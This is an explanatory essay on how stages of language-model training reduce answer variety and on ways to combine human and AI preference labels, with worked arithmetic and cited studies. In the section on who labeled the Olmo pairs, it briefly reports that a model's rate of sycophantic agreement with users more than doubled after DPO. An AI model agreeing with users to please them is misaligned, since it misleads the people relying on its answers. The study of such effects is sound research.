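Kirk and colleagues used an already fine-tuned model as the baseline for RLHF, so they would have missed any loss of variety caused by fine-tuning itself. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each step in a series of small-scale training runs and found that fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect variety differently.

Ai2's Olmo 3 models allow the same comparison on a modern training recipe, because Ai2 released a copy of the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters and all trained from the same base model.

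The Think models reason before they answer. Ai2 fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. To make the Instruct models, which answer directly, Ai2 trained the fine-tuned Think model on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and then ran separate DPO and reinforcement learning stages. Ai2 also made six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without fine-tuning or DPO.

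The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, math, factual questions, instructions, stories, and conversations that included contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and removed any written reasoning. They measured variety in four ways: distinct word sequences, average embedding distance, contradictions between answers, and the Vendi score. The table gives the average embedding distance after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

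| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Stories | 44% | 38% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| PRISM conversations | 25% | 22% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 20% | 14% | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| TruthfulQA questions | 34% | 21% | 21% | 93% | 45% | 33% |
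| School math (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 30% | 61% | 82% | 45% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing during fine-tuning and Instruct as collapsing during DPO. This description fits Think well, but it fits Instruct only on some tasks. On average, fine-tuning had already left Instruct 38 points below the base model, and DPO removed another 23. DPO caused more of the loss than fine-tuning did on six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

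Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Think had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised that to 62%. Training on examples from more sources seems to have restored some of the variety that the two-source examples had removed, although the extra round of training may also have contributed.

The same stage can affect other models differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened to Think.

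DPO reduced Instruct's variety much more than Think's. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little variety left to lose, but the gap is large even in proportion, since DPO removed more than a third of Instruct's variety and about a tenth of what Think had left. They suggest that when a model has already collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little to change. That explanation is uncertain because other models wrote the answers in these pairs, and because DPO gives every pair equal weight at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Think and Instruct were also trained on different preference data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

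### What the measures disagree about

The stories became more alike in meaning, even though their wording became more varied. Between the base model and the final Think model, the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Measuring only wording would have suggested that training made the stories far more varied. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers from a final model contained fewer than two effectively different ones.

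On PRISM, Think and Instruct ended with the same embedding distance but differed on the contradiction measure. Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Think may have kept a range of positions but worded them similarly, or it may simply have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they caution that their measures can't be used to identify which viewpoints a model has lost.

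Sampling settings also affect these numbers. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and kept only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. If one token decided between a funny and a sad goldfish poem, a temperature of 0.6 would turn a 69/31 split into about 79/21, and a poem with a 0.3% share would never appear because of the cutoff. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for all 13 Olmo models, so comparisons among those models are fair, but their figures can't be compared with those of Kirk and colleagues.

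Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning made Think's answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety on any task, but their detailed results show an exception for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and more than doubled for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, from 0.091 to 0.220. Summary quality also fell sharply, so the added variety may have come largely from bad summaries. For stories and PRISM conversations, where variety matters more, suppressing the reasoning changed little.

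### Who labeled the Olmo pairs

Neither set of DPO pairs contained human preference labels. Think's pairs all came from delta learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown for Instruct:

| Instruct pairs | Number | How Ai2 chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | The larger of two Qwen models wins |
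| AI-judged | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 picks a winner and a loser from a pool of 23 open models |
| Multi-turn conversations | 10,000 | The stronger of two models writes the preferred final reply |

According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 made each multi-turn pair with either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the same two Qwen models. It found that larger models wrote longer answers. To keep length from dominating the labels, it limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

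The AI judge may not explain why Instruct lost more variety during DPO. Only Instruct's data included the GPT-4.1 labels, but those pairs also drew on 23 models instead of two, which should have made the candidate answers more varied. Instruct also started DPO with more variety to lose. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome, and some may have increased the loss of variety while others reduced it.

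*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* tested the two main parts of this dataset separately, but measured sycophancy rather than variety. It reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, training on the AI-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt from those two models would show which part of the data reduces variety more, but not whether the labels are responsible, because the candidate answers differ too.

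Some repetition does not depend on who supplied the labels. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models and found that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. They cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. If a habit comes from the training text, replacing an AI judge with people might not remove it. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common names, the models started to overuse other names. They cut the rate of matching names to 0.4% by having the model propose several sets of names and favoring sets whose names had rarely appeared before.

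### When less variety is an improvement

A model's answers can vary because some of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks whose answers a program could check. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in embedding distance remained. On math problems, 57 to 64% remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there had come from errors.

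Narrowing among correct answers still makes it less useful to sample many solutions to a hard problem and take the most common answer, because this vote helps only if the solutions make different mistakes. On the school math problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the final Think model's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its sixteen solutions were also so similar that they amounted to little more than one attempt.

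No program can separate good variety from bad in stories. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, in stories and on average across the 15 tasks (93%), but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model when its rewards have little to do with the task. It doesn't prove that better stories must be more alike, because the RL-Zero models' training never rewarded good stories.

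### People's answers as the yardstick

The base model is a questionable standard, because nothing guarantees that it started with the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. Their collision ratio is the chance that two answers from the model match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match:

R = C(q) / C(p)

Here p gives the proportions of people's answers, q gives the model's, and C is the sum of the squared proportions. Suppose 60% of people asked for a goldfish poem write a funny one and 40% write a sad one. Two people would choose the same kind 52% of the time, so C(p) is 0.52. A model that writes the funny one 99.7% of the time has a ratio C(q)/C(p) of 1.91, so it is too narrow. A model that writes each kind half the time has a ratio of 0.96, so it is slightly more varied than people are.

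Fine-tuning on a limited number of human answers can cause an error in either direction. Averaged over many training runs, the ratio is

E[R] = 1 + ( V + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ ) / C(p)

where V is the variance of the fitted probabilities between runs, and bᵢ is the average error in the probability of option i. The first two terms can't be negative, so on their own they push the model toward narrowness. The last term is negative when the model underestimates popular answers and overestimates rare ones. If every run produces the even split of poems, V is 0, the squared errors add up to 0.02, and the last term is −0.04, which gives the ratio of 0.96. To test the formula, Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. They trained 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes and found errors in both directions.

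They also proved a limit on how large the error can be:

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A divergence of 0.01 guarantees that the two matching rates differ by at most 0.1. A large divergence gives no useful limit, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Training a model to imitate human answers reduces this same divergence. The penalty in RLHF measures divergence in the other direction, from the policy to the reference model, and training trades it off against a reward. Adding preference labels therefore doesn't provide the same guarantee.

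The results with real answers fit the theory. Skobelev and colleagues used four models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, all already tuned to follow instructions and with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on human solutions moved both the low and the high ratios closer to 1. This comparison excluded programs too malformed to analyze, and the models were far smaller than leading ones.

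A drop in variety after tuning may bring a model closer to the range of answers people give or take it further away, and finding out which requires a sample of people's answers.

### An experiment that would isolate the labels

Kirk and colleagues studied models tuned on human labels, Karouzos and colleagues studied models tuned without human labels, and Skobelev and colleagues used no preference labels, so none of these experiments can show whether AI labels narrow a policy more than human labels do. Google's comparison of RLAIF and RLHF came closer because it used human and AI labels for the same pairs, but the two kinds of label differed in format and the evaluation didn't measure variety.

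A better experiment would start with one set of prompts and answer pairs and collect at least ten human votes on each pair. For 10,000 pairs, at the $0.67 per comparison that Google estimated, the votes would cost about $67,000. An AI judge would then label the same pairs in both orders. From these two sets of judgments, the researchers could build four sets of soft labels:

| Label set | Which answer wins | How strongly |
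|---|---|---|
| Human | People's choice | The share of people who agreed |
| AI | The judge's choice | The judge's probability |
| AI choice, human strength | The judge's choice | The share of people in the majority |
| Human choice, AI strength | People's choice | The judge's probability for its own choice |

The two mixed sets help distinguish a judge that prefers the wrong answers from one that is too confident. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer, but the judge prefers the long one with 90% confidence. The third set would favor the long answer by 70 to 30, and the fourth would favor the short one by 90 to 10. The second and fourth sets should produce the narrowest policies if AI labels narrow a policy mainly through overconfidence, while the second and third should if the judge's preference for familiar text matters more.

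The researchers would have to tune the same starting model on each set with the same optimizer, and repeat this several times because results vary from run to run. They would also need to try several values of β. More confident labels have much the same effect as a lower β, so testing only one value could make the AI labels look worse than they are. In the goldfish example, raising β from 0.5 to 3.63 would give the model tuned on 95/5 labels the same 69/31 split that accurate labels produce.

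But β applies to every prompt. If another pair contains a bad answer that people and the judge both reject 95% of the time, raising β to 3.63 would increase that answer's share from 0.3% to 31%. A fair test therefore compares the best combinations of quality and variety that each label set can reach, with people judging the quality.

To measure variety, the researchers could sample sixteen answers per prompt and compare their meaning as well as their wording. They would also need open-ended prompts on which people's votes are split, since on math problems a drop in variety might mostly reflect the removal of errors.

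Repeated tuning would need a separate test, especially for self-rewarding models, which label their own answers between rounds. In the coffee-joke example, the answers narrowed faster when the model judged itself than when a fixed judge did. To find out whether real models behave this way, researchers could do separate runs with fresh human labels, a fixed AI judge, and the current policy as its own judge, using the same number of rounds in each and sampling the answers after every round.

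## Pooling human and AI labels, or dividing the work between them

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to put them in one dataset and train on all of it. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs and an AI judge prefers it in 70%. In a pool of 45,000 human labels and 110,000 AI labels, the share of pairs that the longer answer wins is

(45,000 × 0.55 + 110,000 × 0.70) / 155,000 = 65.6%

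Doubling the AI labels raises this to 67.5%, and a million would raise it to 69.4%. Each extra batch of AI labels moves the pool away from people's preference toward the judge's.

The extra labels also remove very little noise, because with 45,000 human labels the standard error of the 55% is already only about 0.2 percentage points. Pooling, however, adds a bias of nearly 11 points. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often and β = 0.5, a model tuned on the human labels alone writes the long one about 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for a model tuned on the pool.

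Pooling makes more sense when human labels are scarce. An estimate from n human labels has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. An unlimited supply of AI labels has a squared error equal to the square of the judge's bias. The two errors are the same size when

n = p(1 − p) / bias²

With a bias of 15 points, this gives 11, so a dozen human labels measure the preference for length better than any number of AI labels. If the judge were only two points off, it would take about 620 human labels. A reward model has to learn thousands of such tendencies, and the judge's bias differs from one to the next. The same AI labels could therefore improve the reward model on rare kinds of prompt and make it worse on common ones. This may be why Google's researchers saw no measurable gain when they added AI labels to a large human dataset.

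### What happened when researchers varied the mix

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, tested different proportions of human and AI labels while training an AI judge based on Llama 3 70B. To make a synthetic pair, a language model answered a user's instruction, then wrote a similar but different instruction and answered that one. The researchers counted the second answer as the loser, however good it was, because it didn't answer the user's instruction. They then had a model write 15 verdicts with explanations for each pair, kept one that chose the intended winner, and trained the judge to produce similar verdicts.

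The human labels came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers on five qualities. The researchers combined the ratings into one score and gave verbosity a negative weight, so these labels were corrected for length, unlike most human data. They measured the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners.

| Synthetic to human data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
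| Synthetic only | 83.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8% |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7% |
| Human only | 85.6% |

All seven scores fall within 2.5 points of one another and show no steady trend. The mix with five times as much synthetic data tied with the one that was two-thirds human. Each mix has only one score, so differences this small could be due to chance.

These results don't conflict with the pooling arithmetic. Accuracy depends only on which answer the judge prefers, so a shift from 55% to 65.6% in favor of longer answers need not change any verdict, though it can still change how often a tuned policy writes long answers. The synthetic pairs also avoided some of an AI judge's biases because the winner was set by how each pair was constructed.

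The measured improvement also depends heavily on the choice of test. After five rounds of training on synthetic pairs alone, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, but its agreement with people on the MT-Bench conversations had risen only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge seems to have learned from the synthetic pairs how to detect clear failures, but much less about what people like.

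### Dividing the work by subject

A developer can divide the work by subject instead of pooling labels for everything, using AI labels where the judge is reliable and paying people to label the rest. To find out where the judge is reliable, the developer sorts the prompts by subject, collects a sample of human labels for each, and compares them with the judge's labels. With 200 human-labeled pairs in a subject, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three points, which is precise enough to identify a subject the judge handles badly but not to rank two subjects with similar accuracy. Anthropic divided the work in a similar way in Constitutional AI, which used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

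People are an obvious choice for judging matters of taste. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this from the online retailer Wayfair in *The Differential Reasoning Router*. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of which reasoned before answering, checked whether 1,405 product images met eleven rules. Six rules were objective, such as a ban on added text, and the two versions were never both wrong about the same image on any of them. The other five required judgment, such as whether the product was the main focus of the picture. On these, both versions were wrong about the same image in 6 to 17% of cases, depending on the rule. Checking images is a different task from comparing answers, but a judge of humor or tact also lacks a clear criterion.

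AI judges can do badly even on objective subjects, so a developer still needs the audit. In Tencent's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on math pairs than on open-ended ones. For math, a known answer can replace both human and AI labelers. Wang and colleagues made math pairs by sampling solutions until they had one with the right final answer and one without. Training on these pairs raised their judge's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 78.5% to 83.0%. Training on Anthropic's human harmlessness labels raised its accuracy on safety from 69.2% to 87.0%, but lowered it on difficult chat questions from 58.9% to 55.4%.

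Many prompts don't fit under one subject. A worried parent who asks about a child's medicine needs an accurate dose and a kind reply, but if a sorting rule sends the pair of replies to a fact-checking judge, the label may not reflect kindness. An audit also goes out of date as the policy improves and begins to write answers unlike those in the audited sample.

Dividing the labeling by subject can also make a model's answers more varied on some subjects than others. Overconfident AI labels will narrow its answers on the subjects the AI judge covers, even if human labels preserve variety elsewhere. Raising β wouldn't fix this, because it would also weaken the effect of the human labels.

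### Using human labels to teach the judge

People can also label some pairs first, so that AI judges can learn from those labels before labeling the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI applied this idea to 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The pairs already had labels, many of them from AI judges, and the researchers wanted to know which labels to trust.

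A language model began by describing each pair. It noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from the answer, and it wrote a guideline for choosing. Human annotators then checked a small starting set. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers then went through three steps, eight times over:

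1. They trained a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-labeled ones.
2. They searched the unverified data for pairs that resembled the ones the reward model had found difficult.
3. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in their prompts as examples. Each model voted more than once, and the researchers merged the votes.

People labeled more pairs during the process. In the second step, the number of similar pairs the researchers retrieved depended on p, the probability the reward model gave the answer people had chosen. If p was 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.

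This stage produced about a million pairs. People did not label any of the remaining tens of millions. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model agreed with it; otherwise, the AI judges decided, again with human examples in their prompts. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and set aside 14 million.

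The largest reward model trained on the 26 million pairs, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, the earlier model scored 64.2, and GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, scored 67.7.

To find out what had helped, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the method removed. Filtering the new pairs with AI judges, without human examples, improved the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Including similar human-labeled examples in the judges' prompts added 0.9 points. They couldn't test all eight rounds this way because each round depended on the one before, so the benefit of human labels in the full pipeline is uncertain.

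A separate test suggests that much of the benefit came from the information and tools the annotators were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. The three conditions used different sets of pairs, which had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart before the test, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. A developer who buys quick human labels without such support may get little more than an AI judge would provide.

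The filtering in the second stage can also hide disagreement. For example, suppose the existing labels for 100 pairs of goldfish poems favor the funny poem 60 times. If the reward model also leans toward funny poems, it approves those 60 labels, and the other 40 go to the AI judges. If the judges choose the funny poem 95% of the time, they reject 38 of the 40, leaving 60 labels for funny poems and two for sad ones. The 60/40 split has become 97/3.

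Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental model that used the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and its average score rose to 88.6. In the poem example, reversing the 38 overturned labels would make the split 98/2. Most of the benchmarks can't detect this kind of loss because each of their comparisons has a right answer.

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 comes closer, since it checks whether a reward model treats equally correct answers alike. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.2, compared with 90.6 for the best competitor, its widest gap in any of the six categories. Adding the reversed pairs raised the score to 83.9, so they did no visible harm. But these ties are between correct answers to factual questions, so the score doesn't show how the model handles differences in taste.

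### Learning from the clearest pairs

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used human labels to train a model that then labeled new answers. They trained a preference model on half of a human dataset. For each new prompt, the policy wrote 64 answers, and the preference model ran a tournament to find the best and the worst, which became a synthetic pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

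On summaries of Reddit posts, the choice of pair made the difference between harm and help:

| Training data | Accuracy on new human labels |
|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% |
| Plus synthetic pairs of two random answers | 70.2% |
| Plus the best answer and a random one | 69.5% |
| Plus the best answer and the worst one | 72.5% |

The preference model's label for two random answers is often little better than a guess, and the new reward model learns its mistakes. The best and worst of 64 answers are usually far apart in quality, so the label is more likely to be right. Pace and colleagues found that adding these pairs helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, or more. One likely reason is that the policy wrote the synthetic answers, while other models wrote many of the answers in the human data.

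The paper supports the method with a proof. Suppose the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, and the policy can produce some pair with a nearly certain winner. Then, with enough answers, the chosen pair has the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% when ε is 0.1. The limit on error is the weak assumption, because a search for the highest score tends to find the answers that the model overrates most. The researchers saw no sign of this with up to 64 answers.

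Extreme pairs are a poor choice for preserving variety. If the preference model favors funny goldfish poems over sad ones, the best of 64 poems will nearly always be funny and the worst nearly always sad. When such pairs are mixed equally with human labels that favor the funny poem 60/40, the funny poem wins 80% of the comparisons. At β = 0.5, the tuned model would write a funny poem 94% of the time, compared with 69% if it were trained on the human labels alone.

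*West-of-N* uses human labels to train a separate preference model. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used preference labels to train the judge itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B write explanations and verdicts for labeled pairs, then used DPO to make it favor explanations that led to the labeled winner over ones that led to the loser. On new pairs from UltraFeedback, the judge's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.9%, about the same as an ordinary reward model's. On RewardBench, which the judge hadn't trained on, its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.9%. Training only on the successful explanations left its UltraFeedback accuracy almost unchanged.

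A judge trained this way can become worse on subjects outside its training data. When Mahan and colleagues trained one on pairs about math, code and logic, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions but fell from 78.0% to 75.0% on the other questions.

The paper presents the method as a way to match human judgments, but the labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The experiment shows that a judge can learn another labeler's preferences from examples. A judge could presumably learn people's preferences and biases in the same way.

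### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A developer with little money for human labels may want to spend it on the pairs where the AI judge is least certain. The judge first labels every pair in both orders. The developer then keeps a soft label of 97%, for example, but sends a pair with a soft label of 55% to a person. With several judges, the developer can instead send people the pairs on which the judges disagree. Either rule works only if the judge tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

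*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) tested how often this is true. It studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. The tasks were to classify texts, for example by emotion or political leaning, so the results apply only indirectly to preference pairs. Jev gave some labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more on 14 of the 15 main tasks. At least 85% of those labels were correct on only six of the 14 tasks.

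The accuracy of Jev's confident labels varied widely by task. It was 97.5% for figurative language, 61.1% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic, and lowest, at 38%, for rating empathy in messages of support. Jev was confident about 78% of the empathy items, but its accuracy on those was almost the same as on all the empathy items. A developer who sent only the doubtful ones to people would have kept wrong labels for nearly half of the items.

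Some general-purpose models did better when asked to state their confidence in words. At the same 0.9 threshold, typical accuracy was 86% for Claude Opus 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 82% for Jev. But the two Claude models were that confident about only 26% and 19% of items on a typical task, which would leave people to label most of the items. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small set of correct labels for each concept before relying on it.

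Lyu and colleagues tested a similar rule on the Wayfair images. Without human help, the two versions of Gemini were right 68.0% and 69.3% of the time. When people reviewed the fifth of images with the lowest confidence, overall accuracy rose to 82.0%. Much of this gain was automatic, because the researchers counted every reviewed image as correct. Reviewing a random fifth would have raised the reasoning version's accuracy to about 75%, so choosing by confidence added about seven points. Gemini was still wrong on 22 to 23% of the images that people didn't review.

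Looking for errors where judges disagree can miss even more of them. On the rule about the main focus of the picture, the reasoning version was wrong on 20.6% of images, and both versions were wrong on 17.4%, so comparing their answers would have exposed less than a sixth of the reasoning version's mistakes. Judges from different companies might share fewer errors, but the short-story study shows that they can also share a preference.

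### Looking for labels that don't fit

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find doubtful labels, instead of asking the judge how confident it was. An AI judge labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train this reward model on its labels. For each training pair, they compute the margin, which is the reward for the answer the judge chose minus the reward for the one it rejected. A reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs, so a label that goes against them gets a small or negative margin.

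A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern, so the researchers keep it. A large negative margin means the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher, so they reverse the label without human review. People label the pairs in between, starting at the negative end, where mistakes are most common. The researchers add these labels to the ones they trust, train a new reward model and repeat. They also have people check a sample of the pairs with large margins, less than 0.1% of the data, in case the judge has misinterpreted the task.

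Xu and colleagues report that the method matched full human labeling on Anthropic's conversations and on Reddit summaries using 6 to 7% of the human labels. Policies tuned on the resulting data outperformed policies tuned on all the human labels. But matching the labels in Anthropic's dataset is a modest standard, because the company's own researchers often disagreed with them.

The method is better at finding a judge's occasional errors than its consistent biases. If a judge nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that longer answers are better, and the judge's biased labels get large margins. The pairs in which the judge chose a short answer stand out instead. Some of those choices may have been among its best, and the procedure could reverse them automatically. The small check on large margins would catch a judge that was wrong about most pairs, but probably not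 one whose length bias made it wrong about 15% of them.

People are also most likely to disagree on doubtful pairs. This disagreement isn't visible in one person's label, but it will show up across many single labels on similar pairs, as long as the developer doesn't later filter out the minority's choices.

Pace and colleagues suggest that human labels on close pairs may be valuable even when noisy, because people's choices are nearer to the preferences the reward model should learn than another model's guesses are. A developer should still have people label some randomly chosen pairs, because labels on doubtful pairs alone can't show how often the AI judge is confidently wrong.

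### Spending a fixed budget

*Labels or Preferences?* is part of research on learning from human judgments of AI outputs within a budget. An example shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. A developer has 10,000 unlabeled pairs and $3,000. A human label costs $1 and an AI label costs $0.10, roughly the ratio in Google's 2023 estimate. Each pair has a right answer, which a person finds 70% of the time and the AI judge 80% of the time.

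Spending the whole budget on human labels would buy 3,000, of which 2,100 would be right, and leave 7,000 pairs unlabeled. Having the judge label everything costs $1,000 and gives 8,000 correct labels. The developer can then spend the other $2,000 on 2,000 human labels and use them to replace some of the judge's. Assume that the judge is unsure about 2,000 pairs and gets half of them right, and that it gets 87.5% of the rest right.

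| Use of the 2,000 human labels | Correct labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 8,000 |
| One on each of 2,000 random pairs | 7,800 |
| Five on each of 400 doubtful pairs, by majority vote | 8,135 |
| One on each of 2,000 doubtful pairs | 8,400 |

Having people label random pairs makes the data worse, because their labels replace those of an AI judge that is right more often. Getting one human label for each doubtful pair works best here. If people also found those pairs harder and were right only 60% of the time, the total would fall to 8,200, which is still better than using the judge alone.

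The result depends on the judge making more mistakes when it is unsure. If it were right 80% of the time on the doubtful pairs, as on all the others, single human labels would again reduce the total to 7,800, and five votes on each of 400 pairs would raise it slightly, to 8,015. The first hundred dollars or so is therefore worth spending on checking whether the judge is less accurate on the doubtful pairs.

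The example counts correct labels, so it applies to questions of fact or quality. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Human mistakes are more likely to average out during training, so the human labels may be worth more than the table implies.

### What developers disclose about their mix

Developers of open models publish the most detail. Ai2 documented all the preference pairs for Olmo 3, which used delta learning and no human labels. Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 also relied on delta learning. These two models show that developers can build capable open models without buying new human comparisons. Skywork AI still found human labels worth paying for in 2025, and it published its procedure, its sources and the size of the final dataset.

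Leading companies reveal much less. Anthropic's announcement of Claude's 2026 constitution, for example, gives no figures for human or AI labels. Lambert reports that these companies see human preference data as a competitive advantage, which would give them a reason to keep the details private.

Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias helps explain why companies still pay for human labels. A large human dataset can correct an AI judge's consistent errors, which more AI labels can't do. Companies also have to keep buying new labels because old ones compare answers from weaker models, as Wang and colleagues point out. During Llama 2's training, Meta kept collecting human comparisons of the latest version's answers.

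Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, note that a company tuning a model for a client may not be allowed to see all of the client's data. Only the client's own experts can then label the difficult cases, and their time is expensive.

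## Correcting and weighting AI labels with a small human set

A developer who has human and AI labels for the same pairs can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, trace it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. The simplest version corrects an average:

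corrected average = judge's average on AI-only pairs − (judge's average on shared pairs − people's average on shared pairs)

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. Both the judge and people label another 500 pairs from the same source. On these, the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point gap from the judge's 70% on the 10,000 pairs gives a corrected average of 55%.

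The 500 human labels give 55% by themselves, but the AI labels can make that estimate more precise by helping to show how typical the human-labeled pairs are. If the judge had preferred the longer answer in 73% of the shared pairs and 70% of the others, the shared pairs would probably contain more good long answers than usual. The people's 55% would then be a little too high for the full collection, and the formula would lower it to 52%.

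### How much precision the AI labels add

Score each label 1 if the longer answer wins and 0 if it loses. The squared standard error of the corrected average is then

s² = a(1 − a)/N + (d − b²)/n

where a is the judge's average on the N AI-only pairs, d is the share of the n shared pairs on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the gap between their averages. Suppose they disagree on 25% of the shared pairs: on 20% only the judge prefers the longer answer, and on 5% only the person does. The standard error is 0.0218, compared with 0.0222 for the 500 human labels alone. Ten thousand AI labels have added almost nothing.

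A tuned correction gets more out of them by giving the judge a weight, λ:

tuned average = people's average + λ · (judge's average on AI-only pairs − judge's average on shared pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.52, which lowers the standard error to about 0.019, the same as 660 human labels would give. Sargent and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, because an uninformative judge gets a weight near zero.

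The method was developed for ranking models, where human votes are scarce. In an October 2026 snapshot of one math leaderboard, there were too few votes to rule out any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model. The method estimates a separate weight for each pair of models because a judge may predict people's choices well for one pair and badly for another.

A more accurate judge helps much more. If the judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs and disagrees with people on 10% (7.5% in one direction and 2.5% in the other), the plain correction has a standard error of 0.0148. Matching that without AI labels would take about 1,130 human labels.

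The next table shows how the value of 500 human labels changes with the agreement rate. It assumes that AI labels are unlimited and that people and the judge each prefer the longer answer half the time.

| Agreement rate | Worth with the plain correction | Worth with the tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 313 labels | 521 labels |
| 68% | 391 | 574 |
| 75% | 500 | 667 |
| 80% | 625 | 781 |
| 90% | 1,250 | 1,389 |
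| 95% | 2,500 | 2,632 |

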